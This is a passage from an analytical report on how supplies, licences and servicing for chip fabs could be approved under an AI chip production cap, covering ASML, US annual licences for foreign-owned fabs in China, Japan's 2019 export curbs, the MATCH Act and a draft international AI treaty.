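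The second claim is plausible, because an EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes, according to Verdict, and moving one requires special equipment and handling. The automatic monitoring would also help enforce a cap, since inspectors would have a reason to visit if a machine suddenly stopped reporting. If the same connection recorded how many wafers each machine exposed, officials could measure output much better than they could from deliveries of parts or photoresist. But the fab's owner would have to agree to share that information, and ASML would have to resist pressure from its largest customers to hide a breach.

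ASML produced the document in response to an accusation. In April 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick met the company's leaders and raised the concern that an EUV machine might have reached China. Export controls have always kept ASML from selling EUV machines there. Senior US officials later told Bloomberg they had evidence that ASML had sent China equipment for transporting the machines, along with components that could be used in one. They refused to show the evidence, saying it was too sensitive, and would not say whether they had seen any sign of a complete machine.

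ASML denied all of it, saying it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any component, module or equipment specially designed for one. That denial doesn't cover general-purpose parts that an EUV machine can also use, so it could be true alongside a narrow version of the officials' claim.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, defended his country's controls as perhaps the strictest in the world. News.at reported that he told *The Economist* on 2 July that the Dutch government was not investigating the American claim. Some people familiar with the matter called the claim "unconfirmed" but "not unfounded". Many industry experts thought it very unlikely that a complete machine had reached China. Others suspected that components had arrived through ASML's suppliers or other companies, or that the dispute was really about DUV machines and parts, most of which ASML could still legally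 sell to China.

The claim about a complete working machine is the easiest part of the accusation to doubt, because someone would have had to move the machine without ASML noticing and then run it without ASML's engineers, parts or software. Decommissioned machines are harder to judge from the outside because they are switched off, so no signal would stop if someone moved them. ASML says it knows where they are, but an independent inspector would want to see them and check that no important modules were missing. ASML's records also wouldn't show what its suppliers had sold to someone else.

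Neither side is neutral. ASML could lose a great deal of business if the accusation were true, and the Trump administration was already pressing the Netherlands to restrict the company's trade with China. Gilli and colleagues noted at the end of July that nobody had made supporting evidence public, and nothing published since appears to have settled the matter.

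## Annual US licences for foreign-owned fabs in China

Since January 2026, four foreign-owned chip fabs in China have needed yearly US licences to get American machines and parts. The South Korean memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix own three of them, and TSMC owns the fourth. The stated US policy is to let these fabs keep operating but not expand or upgrade. This makes them the closest existing examples of capped fabs, although the United States adopted the policy to hold back China's chip industry, not to limit the world's supply of AI chips.

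None of the four is a leading-edge fab. Two make NAND flash, the memory that keeps data when the power is off, and one makes DRAM, the faster memory a computer uses while running. TSMC's fab makes logic chips, such as processors, with an older 16-nanometre process. The three memory fabs still matter a great deal to their owners, according to figures in TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Annual Site License on Exports to Samsung, SK hynix* (2025).

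| Fab | Owner | Product | Share of the owner's output, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an | Samsung | NAND | 30–35% of its NAND |
| Dalian | SK Hynix, through its subsidiary Solidigm | NAND | 40–45% of its NAND |
| Wuxi | SK Hynix | DRAM | 35–40% of its DRAM |
| Nanjing | TSMC | Logic | about 3% of its total capacity |

Dalian's share of SK Hynix's NAND capacity is uncertain. Blocks and Files' *US clamps down on Samsung, SK hynix fabs in China* (2025) put it at only about a fifth.

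### From one-year waivers to open-ended permission

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of equipment for making advanced chips. According to Notebookcheck, a technology news site, the controls applied to logic chips of roughly the 16-nanometre generation, DRAM at 18 nanometres and NAND with 128 or more layers. The controls were aimed mainly at China's own chipmakers but also covered foreign-owned fabs there.

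Washington let Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC keep importing American equipment for a year, as the South China Morning Post's *Chip maker SK Hynix to complete plant construction* reported. Intel got a one-year authorisation for its Dalian plant, which it was selling to SK Hynix.

A year is a short time to equip a fab. SK Hynix had started a second fab building at Dalian in May 2022. Tom's Hardware's *SK Hynix May Sell Yet-to-Be Completed Chinese Fab* (2023) reported that toolmakers' delivery times were too long for the company to fill the building before its waiver ran out. Installing the machines might also have been a problem, because American engineers needed a licence to work in Chinese fabs. Demand for memory had slumped too. SK Hynix denied that it wanted to sell the building but left much of it empty. In 2026 that empty space became the hardest test of the US policy.

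In autumn 2023 the United States replaced the temporary waivers for Samsung and SK Hynix with indefinite ones, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Battle With China Catches South Korea in the Crossfire*. It did so by extending their validated end-user status, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that licenses US exports, created in 2007. A validated end-user is a named company whose suppliers can ship agreed controlled items to named sites without applying for licences. A committee of officials from the State, Defense, Energy and Commerce departments decides who qualifies. In October 2023, BIS updated the lists of items that Samsung and SK Hynix could receive (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

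The companies could now order most American equipment and move their own used machines between countries. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix on high alert over more potential U.S. restrictions* (2025) reported that in a year SK Hynix had moved equipment worth 115.4 billion won to or from its Chinese plants, and Samsung 47 billion won (about $34 million). An industry source said the firms brought outdated machines back to Korea and sent idle ones to China.

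### The end of validated end-user status

The Trump administration announced on 29 August 2025 that it would end these permissions. In its press release, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security called them a "Biden-era loophole" and objected that no US-owned fab had the same privilege. The bureau's formal rule, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), followed four days later. It removed the Chinese subsidiaries of Samsung and SK Hynix from the list, along with the Dalian plant, which was still listed under Intel's name. TSMC is not in the rule, but it said its Nanjing site would lose the status on the same date as the others, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's briefing *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories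 in China*.

The companies had 120 days to obtain licences, until 31 December 2025. BIS said in the press release that it intended to grant licences for them to operate their existing fabs, but not "to expand capacity or upgrade technology". This policy is in the press release but not in the rule, so officials could change it without amending a regulation.

In the rule, BIS estimated that the removals would produce 1,000 additional licence applications a year, which would take applicants 495 hours at 29.7 minutes each. The estimate leaves out the time officials would spend on each decision and the time a fab would spend waiting for it.

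The estimate is rough, and BIS did not publish the reasoning behind it, but it gives an idea of how many approvals working fabs need. At that rate, the three plants would have generated as many applications in under three weeks as the Iranian channel received in almost eight years. Iraq is a closer comparison, since the UN received around 1,360 of its oil-parts contracts a year. The 1,000 applications cover only items under US export rules. These fabs also buy from Europe and Japan, so a body approving all their supplies would probably have had more applications to review.

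### How a yearly list replaces separate licences

Without a special arrangement, each American supplier needs its own licence. If the Dalian fab wants an etching machine from Lam Research and an inspection machine from KLA, both companies have to apply, and they may have to apply again for parts.

In early September 2025, Commerce Department officials proposed a simpler arrangement to the South Korean government, which they called a "site license", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Annual China Chip Supply Permits for Samsung, Hynix* (2025). As TrendForce described the proposal, Samsung and SK Hynix would request specific quantities of the restricted equipment, parts and materials their Chinese fabs needed once a year. Once Washington had approved the list, suppliers could make deliveries without further permits. Anything beyond the approved quantities would need separate approval.

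The annual licences for 2026 came just before the year began. On 30 December 2025 The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried a Reuters report that Samsung and SK Hynix had received theirs. TSMC confirmed its own the next day. *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China* (Cao, 2025) quoted the company as saying that controlled items could now reach Nanjing "without the need for individual vendor licenses".

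These licences seem to follow the September proposal. The Dalian licence limited how much equipment SK Hynix could bring in, according to The Standard's *SK Hynix conditions new US factory on more US chip equipment exports*. But the Commerce Department has not published the licences, and what is known of their terms comes from company statements and unnamed sources. The permitted numbers of machines and parts are not public.

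A fab can't predict every breakdown when it submits a yearly list of the supplies it needs. If it asks in autumn for 12 replacement vacuum pumps for the coming year and a thirteenth pump fails the following August, its supplier has to get separate approval while the machine stands idle. South Korean officials and executives raised this problem as soon as they saw the proposal, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. government considers annual permits for Samsung and SK hynix*.

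A fab has good reason to ask for 20 pumps every year, even if it might use fewer. Officials could compare the request with what the fab used the year before, but only if they insisted on seeing how many pumps were still in the storeroom. Some extra pumps would do little harm, but extra etching machines would be more serious because the fab could use them to add production while describing them as replacements.

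A one-year licence also gives the US government bargaining power. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK hynix 2026 licenses for chipmaking tool shipments* pointed out that Washington can change the conditions at each renewal, or refuse to renew, depending on its current trade and security policy. A company deciding whether to spend billions on a fab has to plan much more than a year ahead.

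### Upgrades under a policy against upgrades

BIS has not publicly defined "expand capacity" or "upgrade technology", and NAND memory is an example of why definitions are needed. Manufacturers stack NAND memory cells in layers, and a chip with more layers stores more data at a lower cost. By adding layers, a fab can produce much more storage from the same number of wafers each month.

Wang (2026) reported in August that the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix were raising equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027 and upgrading existing production lines (*Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*). According to an October Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips*, Samsung is converting Xi'an from chips with about 200 layers to chips with 286. One source said it was aiming for 5,000 wafers a month of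 the new type in December 2026 and 40,000 a month in December 2027. SK Hynix wants to move Dalian from 192 layers to 240 or more.

If storage per wafer rose in proportion to the number of layers, it would grow by about 43% at Xi'an and 25% at Dalian. The real gains will differ because designers also change the size of the memory cells and how much data each one holds.

Samsung said its work complied with US export regulations and that it was "not expanding production capacity or constructing new manufacturing facilities". But in the same statement it called the work an upgrade, and BIS had said in its 2025 policy that it did not intend to license either capacity expansion or upgrades.

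The licences may be looser than the policy described in the press release. One of Reuters' sources said SK Hynix is authorised to make chips of up to 240 layers at Dalian. If that is right, the fab is allowed to move up to a technical ceiling some way above what it makes now. The source did not say when the company got this permission. It may be left over from the earlier, more generous system, or the Trump administration may have agreed to it despite its announced policy.

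Samsung may also be using a different baseline for what counts as an upgrade. In September 2025, before the policy took effect, Blocks and Files listed 236-layer and 286-layer chips among Xi'an's existing products. A year later, Reuters' sources said the fab's current chips had about 200 layers. If Xi'an was already making some 286-layer chips, Samsung could argue that it is only extending an existing process to more lines. A rule against upgrades needs an agreed record of what each line was making on the day the rule began, and if one exists for Xi'an, it isn't public.

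Reuters could not determine how much of the equipment for these upgrades the US government had licensed. When asked, BIS pointed to the 2025 statement, which says there should be no such licences.

The companies might also avoid the limit by buying elsewhere. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly test AMEC tools*, reported in early August that Samsung and SK Hynix had begun testing etching machines from AMEC, a Chinese toolmaker, about two years earlier for possible use in their Chinese fabs. Etching is critical for NAND because it cuts the very deep, narrow holes that run through all the layers. A company can test a machine for years and never put it into production, so the tests are weak evidence that the upgrades depend on Chinese tools. But a US licence would not normally cover a Chinese machine delivered to a fab in China, so the quantities in a fab's licence restrict it less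 if it can buy more of its equipment from AMEC.

Used machines from Korea are easier for the United States to control because US rules also cover re-exports. A controlled American machine that SK Hynix moves from Korea to Wuxi now needs a licence, as a new one would. Officials enforcing a cap would also have to track these transfers, because they would not appear in the toolmaker's sales.

### Who checks

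Validated end-user status came with security and monitoring measures, according to Tom's Hardware. Much less is known about monitoring under the annual licences. The Commerce Department hasn't said whether its officials visit the fabs, how often, or what they look at. Any visit would depend on China's cooperation because the fabs are in China.

Officials can probably learn a fair amount from Washington by comparing the quantities in a licence with American suppliers' records of what they have shipped and installed. But those records don't show how many wafers a fab processes or how many layers its chips have. Officials would need the fab's own production data to find the number of wafers. The number of layers is easier to check independently, because anyone can buy a finished chip, cut it open and count them, though officials would also have to know which fab made the chip.

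As far as outsiders can tell, the only evidence that Samsung has not added capacity is the company's own word. The claim may well be true, and Samsung has a strong reason to be careful because the US government decides every year whether to renew its licence.

### The empty space at Dalian and the licences for 2027

The limit on expansion has so far held better than the limit on upgrades. SK Hynix's Mod B building at Dalian contains some machines and has room for many more. By 2026 NAND was in short supply and the company wanted to use the space, so its Solidigm subsidiary applied for a licence to equip the building, separate from the annual licence that keeps the rest of the site running.

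SK Hynix argued that this was not expansion because it would be putting machines into an existing cleanroom, not building a new fab, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (2026). On that reading, a fab's capacity is the size of its building. The argument fails under the formula for a fab's output, because adding machines to an empty floor increases the number of wafers made each month, which is why SK Hynix wanted them.

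Solidigm was also considering two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, at a cost of about $45 billion, and it made them conditional on the Dalian licence. It said the extra income from China would help pay for them. The Trump administration wanted foreign chipmakers to build in the United States, so it had to choose between that goal and its export controls on fabs in China.

Solidigm's executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times after late August, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). At a meeting in late October, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, maintained that the United States would not allow more American tools to upgrade or expand the site. But the department never formally refused the application. Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on relations with China, said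 nothing would go ahead "without a green light from the White House".

Solidigm gave up the New York site in early December, according to The Straits Times' *SK Hynix drops plans for US$45 billion chip factory in New York*. The licences for the extra equipment had still not been granted on 4 December. A spokesperson for the state's governor blamed the Trump administration. Another source said a weakening NAND market had also contributed, and prices had fallen in November, so the licence dispute was probably not the only reason.

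This is fairly good evidence that the government meant what it said about expansion, since it kept to its position at the risk of losing a very large investment. Whether the policy benefits America is less clear. Lee (2026) argued in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that Washington risks placing heavy burdens on companies whose cooperation it needs, and noted that Chinese state media had urged Korean firms to resist. YMTC, a Chinese NAND maker, took 38.5% of China's NAND market in the second quarter of 2026, up from 28% for the whole of 2025, while Samsung and SK Hynix both lost share. Reuters attributed their losses partly to difficulty refitting their fabs under US rules. Limiting some fabs but not their competitors shifts production to those competitors as well as restraining it.

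In early November SK Hynix and the department were still negotiating a separate 2027 licence for the ordinary supplies needed to maintain the existing Dalian plant, and there has been no public sign since then that they have finished. The 2026 licences also came in December, so the delay doesn't necessarily mean trouble. But Samsung's plan to make 40,000 wafers a month of its new chips by December 2027 may depend on equipment that it does not yet have permission to import.

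### Differences from the Iranian channel

In the US system one government decides, and its silence does not lead to approval, whereas in the Iranian channel silence eventually did. SK Hynix spent more than three months in talks over Mod B without getting a licence or a refusal, much like an Iraqi contract on hold. A single government can also tie an approval to something unrelated, such as a factory in New York. In Vienna, a government seeking such a bargain would have needed six others to agree.

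A US licence also reaches less far than Resolution 2231, which bound every state. The United States can control American equipment, and in January 2023 it persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of some of their chipmaking machines. It cannot make China restrict sales of machines made by AMEC, a Chinese company.

The applicant is different too. A proposal to supply Iran came from the exporter's government, whereas Samsung and SK Hynix apply for their own fabs, on behalf of all their American suppliers. A single list lets officials see the whole year's equipment at once. If ten suppliers applied separately, each order might look like a routine replacement, and officials could miss that together the orders made up a new production line. But the companies are describing their own needs, and officials know much less about the machines than the people who wrote the list.

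Approving supplies in bulk makes the volume manageable by replacing most of the 1,000 expected applications with one list for each company or site, plus requests for whatever the list left out. Each proposal in the Iranian channel was for a particular sale, so reviewers could ask why that buyer needed a certain machine. But officials approving a year of supplies for Xi'an have to accept many parts before anyone knows which machine they will go into.

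The last difference matters most for a cap agreed between rival powers. Iran's suppliers had a right to check how Iran used dual-use goods, the IAEA had access to the nuclear goods, and Iran sat in the group that reviewed each sale. Neither China, where the fabs are located, nor South Korea, whose companies own three of them, has a comparable role in the annual licences. The United States sets the limit, and only its government and the companies can tell whether the fabs are keeping to it. That may be enough for a national export policy, but under an agreed cap China would be very unlikely to accept the US government's word that a fab in Arizona was within its limit.

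## What happens when parts, materials or service are withheld

The annual US licences give Washington influence over Samsung and SK Hynix because both companies would lose a great deal if supplies stopped. A body that approved supplies to capped fabs would need the same kind of influence. There is little evidence of how much damage a refusal does, because governments have rarely cut off a working fab. Japan slowed deliveries of three materials to South Korea in 2019. Since 2022 the United States has kept its own toolmakers from servicing advanced Chinese fabs, and Congress is now close to extending these limits to ASML and Japanese companies.

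### Japan's licences for South Korea, 2019–2023

On 1 July 2019 Japan's trade ministry announced that from 4 July exporters would need individual licences to send South Korea photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide, or the technology for making them. Previously, one bulk licence could cover shipments for up to three years. Fabs use hydrogen fluoride to etch and clean wafers. Fluorinated polyimide is a plastic film used mainly in flexible screens, so it matters much less to chipmakers.

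Japan said it could no longer rely on South Korea's handling of sensitive goods. South Korea saw the measure as retaliation for court rulings in late 2018 that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for wartime forced labour. Japan denied that it was retaliating.

The measure caused alarm because Japan had supplied over 90% of South Korea's imported photoresist and about 44% of its imported hydrogen fluoride in the first five months of 2019. A licence review could take around 90 days.

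Japan approved the first photoresist shipment after about five weeks, in early August. It first approved hydrogen fluoride gas in late August and the liquid form in mid-November, more than four months after the rule began. In December Japan relaxed the rule for photoresist, allowing some exporters to use a type of bulk licence again.

Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell from about 2,900 tonnes in June 2019 to 479 tonnes in July and none in August. They did not fully recover while Japan's export controls lasted. South Korea imported about $67 million of hydrogen fluoride from Japan in 2018 and about $9 million in 2020, a drop of 86%. South Korea kept receiving photoresist from Japan, which remained by far its largest supplier of that material.

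Neither Samsung nor SK Hynix reported stopping a production line for lack of these materials. South Korea's chip exports fell by about a quarter in value in 2019, but that decline had begun in December 2018 as memory prices collapsed. The slump probably made the controls easier to withstand, because chipmakers with unsold stock had less reason to run at full capacity. The same delays during a memory shortage could have done more damage.

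South Korean companies soon found other sources of hydrogen fluoride. The chemical company Soulbrain expanded its production of the purified liquid, and SK Materials began mass-producing the gas in 2020. The government promised 7.8 trillion won over seven years for research on materials, parts and equipment. Photoresist was harder to replace. The American company DuPont agreed in January 2020 to make EUV photoresist in South Korea, and Samsung reportedly bought some from a Belgian plant part-owned by JSR. Japan's licensing rules didn't cover that plant, but Samsung was still relying on a Japanese company's product.

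In March 2023, when the two countries' leaders met to repair relations, Japan lifted its special controls on the three materials and South Korea withdrew its complaint at the World Trade Organization.

Japan mostly delayed these exports rather than refusing them, so the case shows only that large chipmakers can get through several months of irregular deliveries. If Japan had withheld photoresist for a year instead of five weeks, the result might have been very different, especially since photoresist expires. A supplier that withholds exports also risks losing trade, as Japan did with hydrogen fluoride. Buyers who found another source during the dispute had little reason to go back, and Japan now has less influence over them.

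### What ASML may still sell and repair in China

The Netherlands blocked sales of EUV machines to China in 2019 and extended its controls to the best DUV machines in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. These DUV machines are immersion machines, which print finer lines by placing water between the lens and the wafer. In September 2024 the Dutch government also took over US licensing of two older immersion models, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill* in the opinion newsletter amuse on X.

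ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the Netherlands and Japan let their companies service machines in Chinese fabs even when they would now forbid selling the same machines. ASML and Tokyo Electron can therefore work in fabs known to make advanced chips, while the American toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials cannot. US restrictions also apply to American citizens who work for ASML. In October 2022 the company told its US staff to stop supporting customers in China, though its other engineers could continue.

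No Chinese fab has published output figures from before and after it lost American servicing. The best indirect evidence comes from YMTC, the Chinese NAND maker, where American toolmakers withdrew their engineers in October 2022. YMTC has since gained a much larger share of China's NAND market, so the loss did not cripple it. But this was a partial test, because Dutch and Japanese companies could still service their own machines there. Chinese toolmakers could also supply etching and other equipment, but none offers a proven substitute for ASML's immersion machines.

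### What the MATCH Act would require

Members of Congress introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* in April 2026 to bring allied controls into line with American ones. The main texts are the House bill, dated 2 April, and the Senate bill, dated 13 April.

Under both, US officials would have 60 days from enactment to list the equipment and fabs that the law covers. They would also start talks at once with "allied supplier countries", in practice mainly the Netherlands and Japan. The United States would ask each ally for two sets of controls:

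- a ban in all but name on selling the listed equipment anywhere in China
- licences, which the ally would normally refuse, for exporting anything at all to the listed fabs or servicing machines there.

On day 150, officials would have to tell Congress whether each ally had complied. If an ally had not, the Commerce Department would itself impose the controls on that country's companies. In the Senate version, officials would first have to certify that diplomacy had failed and that more delay would materially harm national security. An ally that later adopted its own controls could get the American ones lifted, but the American controls would return within 60 days if officials found that the ally had weakened its own.

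The United States can claim authority over a Dutch machine because the bills define American jurisdiction broadly. They cover foreign products with any American content, and products containing chips presumably made with American technology or equipment. It is hard to imagine a modern lithography machine that meets neither test. The Commerce Department could also act indirectly, by forbidding the use of essential American components in machines for China.

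The definition of servicing is just as wide. It includes installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training, troubleshooting and maintenance advice, whether in the fab or by telephone. An ASML engineer in Veldhoven who talked a technician at a listed fab in Shanghai through a fault would need a licence.

Existing fabs in China are exempt from the countrywide controls if their owner and its parent company are based outside China and the other countries of concern. The Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC fabs appear to qualify, though they would still need their annual US licences.

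The House Foreign Affairs Committee softened the bill on 22 April. It approved the revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), by 36 votes to 8, according to amuse on X.

| Provision | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House committee text, 22 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
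| One-off extension | up to 90 days | up to 90 days | up to 60 days |
| Allied licences for exports to listed fabs | refuse | refuse | presume refusal |
| US licences for servicing at listed fabs | refuse | refuse | no stated policy |
| Expiry | after 5 years | none | after 5 years |

The difference on servicing may be smaller than it looks. The committee text also requires officials to certify each year that they review applications for service licences "under the same standard". That requirement comes just after a clause that sets a presumption of refusal for exports. Officials could read the phrase as a presumption against servicing too, or only as a demand that allied and American reviewers treat applications alike.

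ChinaTalk says the Act would make chip controls almost immutable, because a president could no longer relax them alone. That is fair for the Senate bill, but under the House versions the law would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

### The argument over the bill

The MATCH Act's sponsors say China depends on foreign machines to make AI chips and will use them to end that dependence. *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, quotes its chairman, Brian Mast, as saying that without these tools, "China can't make their own chips". IO+ reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that Beijing would eventually push ASML out of the market anyway. In Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America’s chip making leadership*, he also promised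 that the bill would put American and allied toolmakers on an equal footing. The complaint about unequal treatment has some basis, because American companies already lose service contracts in China that ASML and Tokyo Electron can keep.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the proposed US restrictions would speed up China's development of rival technology (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). ASML also has a lot of money at stake, since China accounted for 29.1% of its net sales in 2025 and the company expects about 20% in 2026.

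Estimates of ASML's potential loss vary widely. Dassen warned that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14–15%, or nearly €5 billion based on 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). But an earlier IO+ article puts only $1 billion to $1.5 billion of service revenue at risk, and up to $9 billion of total sales. Dassen's figure therefore probably includes lost sales of machines that Chinese fabs would stop buying if nobody could maintain them.

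The Dutch government objects mainly to another country making its export decisions. It called the US bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the restrictions go "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The cabinet and the lower house of parliament have each written to Congress (Omroep Brabant, *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*). The Netherlands would prefer to decide licences case by case, in voluntary cooperation with its allies.

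The EU and France have backed the Dutch. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense* in *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper's own experts also object that the bill undermines trust between allies and that restrictions only make China stronger.

China could also make it harder for companies to comply. IO+ reports that China adopted decrees this year threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions. ASML might then have to break either American or Chinese law. Beijing could also limit exports of critical raw materials, as it has before.

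Some American critics share the sponsors' aim but disagree with their method. Amuse on X argues that the president can already press allies and should be free to accept an imperfect offer. It cites two older models of Dutch immersion machine. The United States had required licences for them, but returned licensing to the Dutch once they tightened their own rules. This is a good example of pressure producing an agreement, but it also supports the sponsors' case, since the Dutch moved only after the United States had acted.

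Both sides assume China wants to replace foreign tools, but they disagree about whether a cut-off now would leave it stuck with ageing machines or give its toolmakers the customers they need to improve. The answer depends on how quickly Chinese fabs can adapt.

### The defence bill for 2027

The sponsors hoped to pass the measure as part of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for half a century. Three House committee chairmen called for this approach on 12 November, and the Senate's version of the measure was Amendment 6585.

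Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval the MATCH Act's sponsors needed. Her sources, who described private negotiations, said the bill had changed little except on servicing. Companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines, but the law would not ban servicing. Hindustan Times reports that allies would have eight months to comply. Both details are closer to the House committee's text than to the two original bills, though the final wording was not public on 4 December.

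The Dutch government rejected the concession on servicing the next day, according to tradingcenter.it's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Sjoerdsma said his government still wanted to stop the bill and, if that failed, would look at ways to resist its application. The article adds that a company allowed to apply for a licence may still not get one. Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the matter with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December.

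Congress still has to pass the defence bill and the president has to sign it, so for now ASML can keep servicing its machines in Chinese fabs under Dutch rules. If the president signed it on 31 December 2026, a 240-day deadline would fall on 28 August 2027. If the softened version becomes law and the allies don't act, US officials would start deciding which repairs ASML could make at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. That would be the closest thing yet to case-by-case approval of lithography service, though the US alone would make the decisions.

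### Stockpiles

Chinese fabs have already adapted to the controls by buying early. They accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times. By one estimate, their stock of DUV machines has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to 340 or more. IO+ puts their DUV purchases between 2024 and early 2026 at over $13 billion.

China would have bought many DUV machines even without stockpiling, because it makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics. But IO+ reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC now have enough machines in reserve for three years of expansion. The MATCH Act's drafters clearly expect more stockpiling, since the Act would require officials who want to extend the deadline to report what they had done to prevent it in the meantime.

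Stockpiling machines protects a fab against a ban on sales, but much less against a ban on service, which under the MATCH Act would include installation. Some of the stockpiled machines might therefore never reach full speed.

### Other repairers and idle machines

No public record shows how long ASML's immersion machines run in China without ASML's servicing, so claims about the effects of a service ban are forecasts. IO+ expects yields in Chinese fabs to deteriorate within 12 to 18 months. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a Washington advocacy group's endorsement of the bill, predicts that Huawei's machines could become obsolete within a few years. FDD Action wants the bill to pass, and neither forecast is based on a published test.

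Others expect Chinese companies to take over the work. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted by Hindustan Times, thinks the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to make lithography machines, which could hire ASML's local staff. It could also take machines apart and study them. This would give China a repair industry, which it has had little reason to build while ASML was available. The first years would probably be hard, because experienced staff can adjust a machine but cannot easily make a replacement lens or laser.

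Fabs could also take parts from idle machines, and China has far more machines to draw on than any single fab. Chinese fabs could dismantle 34 of their 340 DUV machines for parts and still have 306. But the machines are different models owned by competing companies, so the parts would not always fit or be for sale. A government that treated the shortage as a national emergency could probably force companies to share. Reusing parts would keep some machines running longer, but the number of working machines would keep falling.

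### More exposures on older machines

SMIC already makes AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950 by repeating DUV exposures instead of using EUV. Hindustan Times, citing industry insiders rather than SMIC, reports a yield of about 40%, compared with a usual 80%.

Output falls by more than the yield does, because extra exposures also use up machine time. If exposures rose from 40 to 60 per wafer while the yield fell from 80% to 40%, the same machines would process two-thirds as many wafers, with half as many good chips on each, so the fab would produce a third as many good chips. The exposure counts are assumptions, but the example shows why a fab without EUV needs so many more DUV machines, and why it would lose more output if those machines broke down.

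This adaptation may be near its limit. David Dai of the broker Bernstein says Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with their present tools. They could still make more chips of the current generation by adding machines or improving the yield. Raising the yield from 40% to 60%, for example, would give them 50% more working chips from the same wafers. China's output of AI chips could therefore keep growing even if the controls stop the chips from improving.

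### Chinese toolmakers

Bernstein estimates that Chinese companies accounted for more than 25% of the chipmaking tools sold in China in 2026, up from less than 10% in 2021, according to Hindustan Times. This supports ASML's warning that restrictions help its competitors, though the Chinese government was paying for domestic tools well before 2021. The figure also covers all types of tool, and China lags most in lithography.

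Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that China has no domestic equivalent of ASML's immersion machines for volume production. The closest candidate comes from SMEE, a Shanghai toolmaker, but nobody has confirmed that a fab uses it in production. The MATCH Act would also make it hard for companies like SMEE to buy foreign optics, lasers and other components for their machines, because their own factories would count as listed facilities.

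The reported Chinese EUV prototype, which had made no working chips by late 2025, is even further from regular use. A fab needs dozens of machines that run day and night, along with spare parts and people who can repair them, so the prototype will not help a Chinese fab that loses ASML's service in 2027.

China's progress in making its own chipmaking tools matters more for an agreement meant to last ten or fifteen years than for a shorter one. If China eventually makes its own EUV machines, a Dutch refusal to supply them will no longer limit its fabs. An approval system would then work only if China also submitted its own toolmakers' deliveries for approval.

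## An approval procedure for supplies to capped fabs

The nearest published equivalent of a procurement channel for fabs is in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would halt work towards artificial superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Under Article VI, members could sell or transfer equipment for making AI chips only with the coalition's approval.

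The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about AI chips. The coalition would normally approve sales of chips within and between member states. Equipment sales would carry no such presumption, and every member of an Executive Council would have to agree to them. At first only the United States and China would sit on the council, so either could block a sale of equipment to any fab in the coalition, even a sale between two American companies. The coalition would normally refuse exports of chips or equipment to countries outside it.

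Scher and colleagues explain the difference by noting that an AI chip is typically useful for a few years, while chipmaking machines can add to supply for much longer. They are especially worried about a country that joins, builds up a chip industry and then leaves. The council would therefore judge each transfer by the risk that the receiving state will divert the equipment or withdraw.

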